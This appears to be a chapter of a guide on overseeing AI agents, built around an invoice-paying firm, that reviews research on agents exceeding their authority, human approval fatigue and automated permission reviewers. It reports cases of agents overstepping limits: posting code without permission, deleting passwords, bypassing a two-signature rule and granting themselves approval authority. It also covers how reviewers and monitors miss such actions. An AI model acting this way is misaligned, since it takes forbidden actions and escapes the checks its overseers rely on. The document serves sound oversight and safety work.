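### Whether a person and an AI do better together

The review inequality assumes that a reviewer improves on the agent's decisions. Whether it does depends partly on whether the reviewer or the agent is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis used 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by their typical spread. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

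People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). The results varied with the kind of task. When people decided between fixed options, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as text or an image, it did better (g = 0.19), although this estimate came from only 34 effect sizes and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

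Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. Together they outperformed either one alone when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were correct 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were correct 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

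Most of those systems predate today's generative AI, but newer evidence shows a similar pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the invoice firm should have the agent match bills to orders while the bookkeeper handles disputes and new accounts, instead of having both judge every payment.

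The strongest evidence on the other side comes from conversations with AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with one of two models. People alone got 55.5% right. The stronger model, GPT-4o, got 71% alone, and people working with it did better still. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. Both models are now old, and a much stronger model might leave people with less to add.

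A second dataset covered 1,621 people, some of whom worked alone while others received advice from an AI but could not discuss it with the AI. On every question that the AI got wrong, people who received its advice did worse than people who worked alone. An approval prompt is closer to this one-way advice, since the bookkeeper sees a proposed payment and accepts or rejects it. Letting the bookkeeper question the agent might work better, though answering multiple-choice questions is very different from checking payments.

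In medicine, too, the benefit depends on people catching the AI's mistakes. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) found that the combination beat both the doctors and the AI in three of seven studies. In the other four, the AI beat the unaided doctors, who corrected too few of its errors for the combination to beat the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone because they made different mistakes that cancelled out. A bookkeeper who knows the suppliers may likewise make different mistakes from the agent.

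The AI can help by being less confident when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When the confidence separated them better, participants with AI advice were more likely to outperform both the AI alone and their own unaided work.

These experiments mostly count correct answers, so they treat a $40 error and a $20,000 error alike. The firm might accept slightly lower overall accuracy to prevent more of the expensive mistakes. And, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing an AI's suggestions apply to reviewing an agent's actions.

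### What workers want to hand over

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about which of 844 computer-based tasks they wanted an agent to take over. For 46.1% of the tasks, workers on balance favoured full automation, even after considering whether they enjoyed the task and might lose work. Their most common reason was to free time for more valuable work. Workers in arts, design and media favoured automating only 17.1% of their tasks.

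Shao and colleagues also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which measures how much a task needs a person.

| Level | Human involvement |
|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task alone |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input |
| H3 | The person and agent are equal partners and outperform either alone |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to succeed |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement |

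In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose H3. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary. The experts' ratings date from early 2025, and agents have improved greatly since, so the gap may now be wider.

Shao and colleagues treat the workers' answers as the level of involvement they want, but the survey question was about how much collaboration would be needed "to complete this task effectively". Someone could want to do less of a task and still believe it needs a person. The option for H3 also read only "Moderate Collaboration Needed" and did not mention equal partnership or outperforming a person or an AI working alone. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence that workers want such partnerships, and it does not show that the partnerships perform better.

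Workers do have information that is necessary for the review calculation. A bookkeeper may know which suppliers often send incorrect bills, which payments they would notice going wrong, and which checks they already skip. They may also care about what work is left. In nearly half of the survey responses that at least moderately favoured automating a task, respondents gave its repetitiveness as a reason. A bookkeeper who stops typing invoices but has to approve fifty payments a day still has a repetitive job.

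## Setting the limits of an agent's authority

The invoice agent needs a connection to the bank to pay even routine bills. That connection may also let it pay any other bill, add a new supplier or empty the account. The owner has to decide which of these actions the agent may take, and which limits to enforce in software as well as state in writing.

### Being able to act and being allowed to

An agent's tools and passwords determine what it can do. Its scope of authority is the set of actions its principal has allowed, which is often much smaller because access tends to come in large bundles. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that works with code repositories. A user who only wants it to read a bug report may log it in with a common kind of access token, which gives it about 40 tools in every project the user can open. Sixteen of those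 tools can make changes. The paper also cites a test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

An instruction in ordinary language leaves both the details of the task and the agent's permissions open, so the agent has to guess at them. "Clear the unpaid invoices" doesn't specify whether the agent may email suppliers. If the agent emails one to ask for a missing order number, the owner might be grateful, or might be annoyed that the supplier now knows the firm has lost its paperwork. The action alone doesn't show whether the agent had permission. As *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out, sending a user's passport and bank details to an outside address could be theft or part of a visa application that the user requested.

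An out-of-authorization action is one that exceeds the agent's authority, even if it does no harm. People can object to such an action even when the work is good. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this "delegation regret" in *Assistant or Actor?*. They had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. In one, it wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing a preview. On five-point scales, the students rated the result's success at 3.7 on average and their wish for the agent to ask first at 4.65. All 20 complained that it had sent the email without asking.

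When the agent checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit, a task with higher stakes, students' wish to be asked averaged only 2.4. They could check the agent's answer before acting on it, but couldn't take back the email. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so the study can't isolate the reason. One student told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a review, so even an explicit instruction can leave out a limit that the person giving it takes for granted.

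### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark that tests how well agents infer such limits. The researchers drew on sources such as news reports, online forums and research papers to collect 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. For each case they wrote an "authorization contract" with three parts: the principal's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that the instruction did not authorise. The agent sees the instruction but not the unauthorised actions. The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent.

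In one task, a programmer asks the agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult an online forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but the contract forbids it to post on the forum through the programmer's account. In the run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the agent exceeded its authority by posting a reply containing sensitive code, then reported the correct fix. A test that checked only the fix would have counted this as a success, and a programmer who read only the agent's answer might never have learned about the post.

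The researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, but made sure the agent could complete every task without them. The agent could also question a simulated user. This user explained what they wanted if asked and refused any forbidden action the agent proposed, but never volunteered a warning. The tests covered four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Each model attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

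The agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. The rate was nearly the same, 19.1%, among runs in which the agent finished the job.

More reasoning did not reliably change how often agents overstepped. The overall rate was 19.3% at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. The agents also showed little sign of taking more care when more was at stake. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would do direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

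Ordinary pressures led to more overstepping than malicious ones. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when they came across text planted to mislead them, and in 23.5% when the pressure was innocent, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut. The planted text was fairly standard, so a skilled attacker might do better. Still, the invoice firm can't treat overstepping only as a security problem. An agent told to pay March's bills might also pay an April bill in the same folder that is marked "urgent".

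Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them, but this holds only if everyday tasks resemble those in the benchmark. Every benchmark task derives from a known failure and puts the agent under some pressure to repeat it, while many everyday tasks do neither. Firms can also block actions that the researchers left open. On the other hand, the automated judge checked only for the forbidden actions listed in each contract, so it would have missed any others. Each run also had a five-minute deadline, and a longer job gives an agent more chances to overstep. The rate in everyday use could therefore be much lower or, for some long jobs, higher.

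Agents that consulted the simulated user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. Those that asked overstepped less often with every model and harness. But the agents chose when to ask, so this doesn't prove that asking kept them within their authority. They may have asked more often on tasks where the limits were easier to notice, and where they were less likely to overstep anyway. The researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, but that would not remove this difference between tasks. The simulated user was also always available and followed a script that refused forbidden actions, which real people may approve.

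In 68.4% of the 313 runs where the agent both overstepped and asked the user something, it asked its first question only after it had already taken a forbidden action. The invoice agent's instructions should therefore specify when to ask, such as before submitting a payment to a new account.

### Whether it helps to write the limits down

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent what it may and may not do. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overeager Coding Agents* with a benchmark called OverEager-Gen. In one scenario, a user asks a programming agent to tidy a folder that contains temporary files, project notes and an old file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The agent is supposed to delete only the temporary files, but three of the four agents in the example also deleted the passwords.

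The researchers wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 pilot scenarios, identical except that one stated what the user had consented to. Claude Code running on the model GLM-4.6 overstepped in 0.0% of scenarios with the statement and 17.1% without it. Without the statement, the rates for two other models rose from 3.9% to 15.8% and from 3.9% to 21.1%.

This result casts doubt on earlier tests that spelled out the limits in the prompt. Such tests measure whether an agent can follow a list, and an agent that follows it perfectly may still overstep when a real user says only "tidy this up". Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by not listing the forbidden actions in anything the agent could see.

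The effect was much smaller in the main set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the prompt style, files and distractions. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of these scenarios when no limit was stated and 11.8% when one was explicit, a gap that could be due to chance. Qu and colleagues regard the 17-point effect as an upper bound because the pilot scenarios were unusually sensitive to wording. The pilot results were also less stable, with one rate at 21.1% in one version of the test and 6.6% in another.

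The 11.8% may be the more useful figure for someone writing instructions, because it is how often the agent overstepped even when the prompt stated the limit. The researchers had switched off approval prompts, so in ordinary use a person might have stopped some of these actions.

How often an agent oversteps also depends on the harness. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu et al., 2026) ran 10,000 harmless programming tasks on 20 combinations of harness and model, and recorded overstepping in 19.51% of the tasks. Harness differences explained 56% of the variation among the combinations, and model differences explained 21%. The overall rate shows how much overstepping the researchers could provoke, not how much to expect in normal use. Their program favoured scenarios that had already caused trouble, and it counted files that the agent added or deleted even if the user would have been happy with the change. The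 OpenHands harness had the lowest rates in the earlier study, between 0.2% and 4.5%, but the highest average in this one, at 36%. A firm should test its own setup before using either ranking to choose a product.

Where the owner writes a limit can matter more than whether it is written down at all. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks that they could not fully complete without breaking a rule. The rule was either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the task directed the agent to. When the harness included an instruction to keep going until the job was done, agents broke the rule in 8.5% of runs if the user had stated it and 43.6% if it was in the document. They had nearly always seen the rule before breaking it. Without the instruction to keep going, the rates were 4.7% and 32.2%. The 12 models were all publicly downloadable,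 and with that instruction their rates for rules in documents ranged from 1.0% to 89.7%, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular agent.

In one run, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. The agent, using Google's small Gemma 4 12B model, tried to sign in the name of an authorised person, but the software rejected the attempt. The agent then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second automated reminder to continue, it released the money through a procedure reserved for payments the bank had returned. When the user stated the two-signature rule in the instruction, the same model did not pay even after six reminders.

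The invoice firm should therefore put its payment rules in the agent's standing instructions, not just in a finance manual that the agent can look up. The rules will also remain there when the harness shortens a long record. The firm should avoid telling the agent to finish its task no matter what happens.

Weak wording can also make a rule less effective. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Grok and DeepSeek models complied much less with anything short of a direct command, while several other models complied equally well with softer wording. An owner can deal with this by writing "must not" instead of "should avoid". In the same study, compliance also collapsed when a manager claimed to authorise an exemption. That problem is harder to solve for a firm that pays invoices, because fraudsters often pretend to be the boss. The instructions should name the people who can grant exceptions,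 and the agent needs a way to confirm that a message came from them.

Even an explicit ban in an agent's prompt sometimes fails. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory still held withdrawn instructions. The agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials where the prompt contained no rule against it and in 12.9% of trials where the prompt explicitly banned it. The two groups covered different actions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the ban. When the prompt banned transfers above a stated limit, agents still made them in 3.9% of trials. That failure rate may be tolerable for a formatting rule, but not for a payment limit that a bank's software could enforce every time.

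### Limits that software enforces

An instructed limit is text that the model reads, and it works only if the model interprets the text correctly and follows it. An enforced limit is a check outside the model that blocks the action. The difference matters in practice, as one AI safety researcher learned when she told an agent to "confirm before acting" and it started deleting her emails anyway, an incident that Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

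*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several points at which software can limit an agent. The software can hide a tool completely or allow it only when the current step needs it. It can also check the details of each request, such as the recipient and the amount, and limit how much data the tool returns. If the invoice agent has no tool for sending email, it cannot email a supplier by mistake. But it needs the payment tool, so the software has to check each payment.

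These checks can have little effect on running time or cost. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes turning written customer service rules for an airline and a shop into code that checked an agent's actions. When the agents broke the rules, the checks improved compliance without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed. Average running time changed by less than 7% and the cost of using the model by less than 4%. Most of the effort probably goes into writing the checks, since each set of rules was hundreds of lines long.

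Software can enforce only the limits it can check. It can refuse a payment above $500, but it can't tell whether a consultant worked the hours on the bill. Checks are also less reliable if an AI model has to decide when they apply, which isn't necessary for a limit on amounts or account numbers. Yan built a system in which a model sorted an agent's tools into categories, such as spending money or deleting things, so that a user could ban a whole category. In simulations, the system failed to block 14% of the tools that a ban should have covered.

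The agent also must not be able to change its own limits. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, an agent needed approval for a code change from someone with authority over that code. It used an emergency option to give that authority to a reviewer who had already approved the change, and the software then let the change through. Any emergency payment option at the invoice firm should require a password that only a person has.

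### A written grant for the invoice agent

The owner can put all this into a short written grant of authority. It should state the goal, the permitted and forbidden actions, a spending cap, an expiry date and the cases in which the agent has to ask. The owner should decide what in each part will be enforced by software. The amounts below are invented, but would suit a firm whose invoices are mostly small.

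| Part | Instruction to the agent | What software enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pay suppliers what the firm owes them by the due date. If you are unsure about a bill, leave it unpaid and report why. | Nothing; people check the results |
| Permitted actions | Read invoices, orders and delivery records. Pay a bill of up to $500 if it is within $10 of its order, the goods have arrived and the supplier has used the same bank account for a year. | The agent can read these records but not edit them. The payment tool compares each payment with them. |
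| Forbidden actions | You must not contact suppliers, change bank details, pay expense claims, reject a bill or split one into several payments. | The agent has no tools for email or for editing supplier records. The payment tool accepts each invoice number once. |
| Spending cap | Pay no more than $10,000 a day in total. | The bank refuses anything above the cap. The agent uses a separate account that holds only one day's money. |
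| Expiry | This authority ends on 31 March 2027. | The agent's bank access stops on that date. |
| When to ask | Ask the bookkeeper before paying any bill that does not meet these conditions. If you get no answer, do not pay it. | The payment tool blocks these bills until the bookkeeper approves them from a separate login. |

The goal replaces "clear" with "pay suppliers what the firm owes them" and makes it explicit that an unpaid bill can be acceptable. Lee and colleagues' agents had no permission to leave work unfinished. The grant also forbids the agent to reject bills, because the supplier would bear the cost of a mistake. The agent can still report that a bill looks like a duplicate and let the bookkeeper decide.

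The $500 limit applies to each payment separately, so a fraudster could still send thirty false bills for $450 each. The daily cap would stop the later payments, and the separate account keeps the rest of the firm's money out of reach if the agent or the payment tool fails. Both limits have to cover any sub-agents, or the agent could exceed them by delegating payments.

An expiry date makes the owner reconsider the grant instead of leaving it in force. The owner has to cancel the agent's access as well as the written instruction, because old instructions can remain in the agent's memory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and recommends tying permissions to the current task and requiring fresh authorisation for anything outside it. The firm could do this by opening the agent's bank access for an hour each morning and closing it when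 the payments are done.

Before the agent handles real money, the owner can test it on old invoices with the bank disconnected. The test should include awkward cases, such as a disputed bill or an email that appears to come from the boss and asks for an exception. The owner should run each case several times, because a single clean run is weak evidence that the agent will stay within its limits. When Zhang and colleagues ran their agents three times on each of 30 tasks, 24.3% of the agent-task combinations included a forbidden action in at least one run.

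### The cost of narrow limits

An agent with narrow authority interrupts people more often and leaves more work undone. Suppose 200 of the firm's 1,000 monthly bills don't match their orders exactly, and the bookkeeper spends five minutes on each, or nearly 17 hours a month. If 120 of those bills are within $10 of the order, perhaps because of small delivery charges, the $10 tolerance reduces the work to under seven hours. At $3 a review, it saves $360 a month. The tolerance is worthwhile if reviewing those 120 bills would have recovered less than $3 per bill on average.

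Limits don't always reduce how much work an agent completes. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness. Because every task had an authorised route to completion, the combinations that overstepped more did not complete more tasks. In Lee and colleagues' tasks, however, obeying the rule always meant leaving something unfinished. The invoice firm will have both kinds of case. Most bills from regular suppliers can go through under the grant, but an urgent bill from a new supplier has to wait for the bookkeeper, even if the delay holds up a job.

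The owner could also write a grant that leaves most decisions for later. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant during a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This second group chose "ask" for 81% of their rules.

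The rules reduced the average number of approval prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time people spent setting them. People with rules also blocked fewer of the excess actions, about 40% compared with about 60% for people who judged every action. Of the 148 excess actions that went through under the rules, people had approved 133 at a prompt. The study can't show why they approved more, and Yan assigned some participants to the rules group later instead of at random. The rules might save more time over weeks of use, because people would set them only once.

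An "ask" rule is most useful when the answer depends on details that the bookkeeper can see and the owner can't predict. In other cases, the owner should either allow the action or ban it. More detailed rules are not always better. Pochampally and colleagues warn that people who face too many options may simply accept settings that are too loose or too strict.

The owner can give the agent narrow authority at first and adjust it based on the bookkeeper's decisions. If the bookkeeper has approved every bill from a courier for three months, the owner could let the agent pay that courier without asking. First, though, someone should check a sample of those bills against the deliveries, because the bookkeeper may have approved them without reading them.

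## Testing whether the reviewer catches errors

To measure a bookkeeper's catch rate, the share of bad payments they would stop, someone has to plant known errors among the real payments, because an approval log only shows which payments the bookkeeper allowed. Anthropic has measured catch rates for people supervising a programming agent and for the automated reviewer that now replaces them by default.

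### What people catch at an approval prompt

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They answered approval prompts while they worked in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

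The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that they had blocked. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

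Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of single prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The company thinks this suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex. That may be true, but rejection rates don't measure how many errors people catch. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. People also reject plans without mistakes when they want something done differently. The experiment is better evidence because the experimenters knew which command was bad.

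The experiment has limits. The testers had no stake in the code, and some may have noticed the command but assumed that nothing in a test environment needed protecting. A bookkeeper looking at the firm's own bank balance would probably take more care. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic was also measuring its own product, in support of a change it was about to make. It didn't publish how often the reviewer blocked safe commands in this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted on his blog that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he pointed out that 11% of the commands still got through and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

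People can do much better than 13.6%. In Yan's study, participants who judged every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones. The prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, so participants often saw actions worth refusing. Anthropic's testers had only one bad command to find in a whole session. Approval also varied with the kind of action. Of Yan's participants who judged every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of those who allowed the phone call may have wanted it.

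Participants in Yan's study felt about equally in control under all three permission systems, even though one system let through considerably more excess actions. So the invoice firm can't find out how well its reviews work by asking the bookkeeper.

### Why people approve what they should stop

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. An approval prompt encourages this because the bookkeeper sees the agent's proposed payment before working out what the firm owes. As prompts accumulate, approval fatigue makes the bookkeeper less likely to check each one properly. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Three months of approvals may therefore reflect habit or lack of time, so they don't prove to the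 owner that the bookkeeper trusts the agent.

Even an alert reviewer can't catch an error without seeing the relevant information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31 cases, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, an agent might ask for permission to run a setup script, which looks routine, without showing the dangerous code inside it. Similarly, a payment prompt that shows only a supplier's name and the amount, $1,240, would not reveal that the supplier's account number changed yesterday.

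Being careful about an agent's results doesn't seem to make people much more careful about its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

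Developers who knew about the risks tended to be less careful. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. It seems unlikely that hearing about problems makes people careless, and those who hear about them may differ in other ways, such as how much they delegate. But a warning email is unlikely to be enough to make the bookkeeper review the agent's work carefully.

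Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to passwords. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show that inspecting the changes made developers more careful. Still, a list of changes gives a reviewer something specific to check, and a prompt could do the same for a bookkeeper by showing the new account number next to the old one.

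### Whether overseeing an agent makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires, which they consider a deeper problem than inattention. They blame the way companies build and deploy agents.

They argue that the user has to both get the task finished and police the agent doing it. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people fall back on shortcuts. Developers assume, for example, that the agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passed a test. As the agent does more of the work, the user gets less practice, loses skill and becomes less prepared to step in during the rare emergencies when a person is most needed.

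Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company treats users' approvals as a sign of success and trains its models on them, tired users will reward whatever is easiest to approve. Models could learn to write confident summaries that people skim. This could happen unintentionally wherever a company wants careful checking but measures approval.

The first part of this argument has good support. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with approval fatigue, and in Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers rated at least half of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker. It comes mostly from personal accounts, older research on automation, and studies of people who use AI for tasks such as writing essays. None of it is based on tracking agent overseers over several years, so the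 feedback loop is a hypothesis.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. There is some evidence of adaptation, though, because experienced Claude Code users rely more on automatic approval but also interrupted the agent more often in usage records cited by Wu and colleagues. These users may have switched from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble, but it is unknown whether they catch more errors that way.

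Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies under six headings, shown here with examples for the invoice firm.

| Remedy | At the invoice firm |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | The bookkeeper writes down what the firm owes before seeing the agent's figure |
| Fewer, better-designed decisions | Software checks the arithmetic; the bookkeeper sees related bills together |
| Monitoring of the reviewer | The owner plants known errors and watches for falling review times |
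| Training | The bookkeeper processes some invoices without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling | Two people take turns, with breaks |
| Role design | The reviewer has no target for the number of bills paid |

Mitchell and colleagues drew these remedies from research on human-computer interaction, automation and fatigue, though some of the monitoring ideas are their own. Few have been tested with people overseeing AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues also admit that monitoring a reviewer is a form of workplace surveillance, that people can learn to game any measure, and that users may dislike systems that stop them relying too much on AI. Anthropic's figures suggest that adding breaks would not be enough by itself, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

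### How an automated reviewer works

In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness first applies fixed rules to each action the agent requests. These rules let the agent read and search files without further review. They also let it edit files inside the project folder, because those edits are usually easy to inspect and undo. Most other actions go to the classifier, a separate AI model.

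The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the results that tools return, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker could hide instructions there. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. As a result of these removals, the classifier sometimes lacks facts it needs. If the agent asks to cancel job 123, for example, the remaining text may not show whose job that is.

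The reviewer then decides in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, the second reasons through the same material before deciding. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. With both stages, the figure fell to 0.4%.

The classifier works from more than twenty default rules, written in ordinary language, covering actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, only the rule against sending data outside is absolute by default. The user can override the others by asking for the exact action. For example, the agent needs a direct instruction to overwrite a project's shared history, because "Clean up the repo" does not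 authorise it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route or asks the user. After repeated blocks, control returns to the user, or the program stops if nobody is there. Users can also list actions that always need a person's approval, even in auto mode. But Anthropic's documentation says auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions. That is a drawback if the agents that ask questions are the ones that stay within their authority, as the benchmark results on overstepping suggested.

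OpenAI's version, Auto-review, lets Codex act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and sends only requests to act outside it to a second agent for review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 720 needed review, and under manual approval a person would have had to review them all. The reviewing agent rejected seven. Codex found another way forward in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

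### How often automated reviewers are wrong

Anthropic got a worse result than 89% when it tested an earlier version of auto mode, before the experiment with paid testers. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than the user had agreed to. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of a set of broadly similar artificial cases.

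Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates when the request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as clearing out old files without being told clearly which ones. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because more than a third of all the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the classifier did not check. The classifier also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did check. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's results, because their tasks were so different from ordinary use.

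In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in the autumn with newer software and added two other products. They counted an action as out of scope if it affected anything the task's answer key did not permit the agent to change.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
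|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% |

None of the three reviewers was measurably more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorised one. The Claude Code result rests on only 24 out-of-scope actions, and the number missed ranged from 10 to 16 when the researchers repeated the decisions. Stronger models did not reliably help. One appeared to eliminate almost all of Claude Code's misses, but only because it refused to give second-stage verdicts and the harness treats a refusal as a block.

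The cause was mostly missing information. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of numbered work tickets, but the answer key allowed it to delete only files that the user owned. Nobody had told the agent or the reviewer about this restriction, and a person without that information would presumably have approved the deletion too.

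Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating what the agent could change. On the same 143 actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers blocked only 2% or 3% of authorised actions. When the agents attempted the tasks again with the added sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. This is probably the best case, because the researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key, while a real owner will forget to mention some things.

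Some errors remained even with clear rules. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one test it recognised that 30 medium-risk actions had little authorisation but still approved 16 of them, usually because the possible damage seemed small or reversible. An invoice reviewer that worked this way might approve a $60 payment against an explicit instruction.

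These results are compatible with the 89%. Anthropic's planted commands were obviously dangerous, while the out-of-scope actions looked ordinary and were wrong only because of a limit that nobody had written down. At the invoice firm, software can detect a payment to an account that the supplier has never used, but it can't detect that the owner agreed on the phone yesterday to dispute a bill unless the owner has recorded that where the software can read it.

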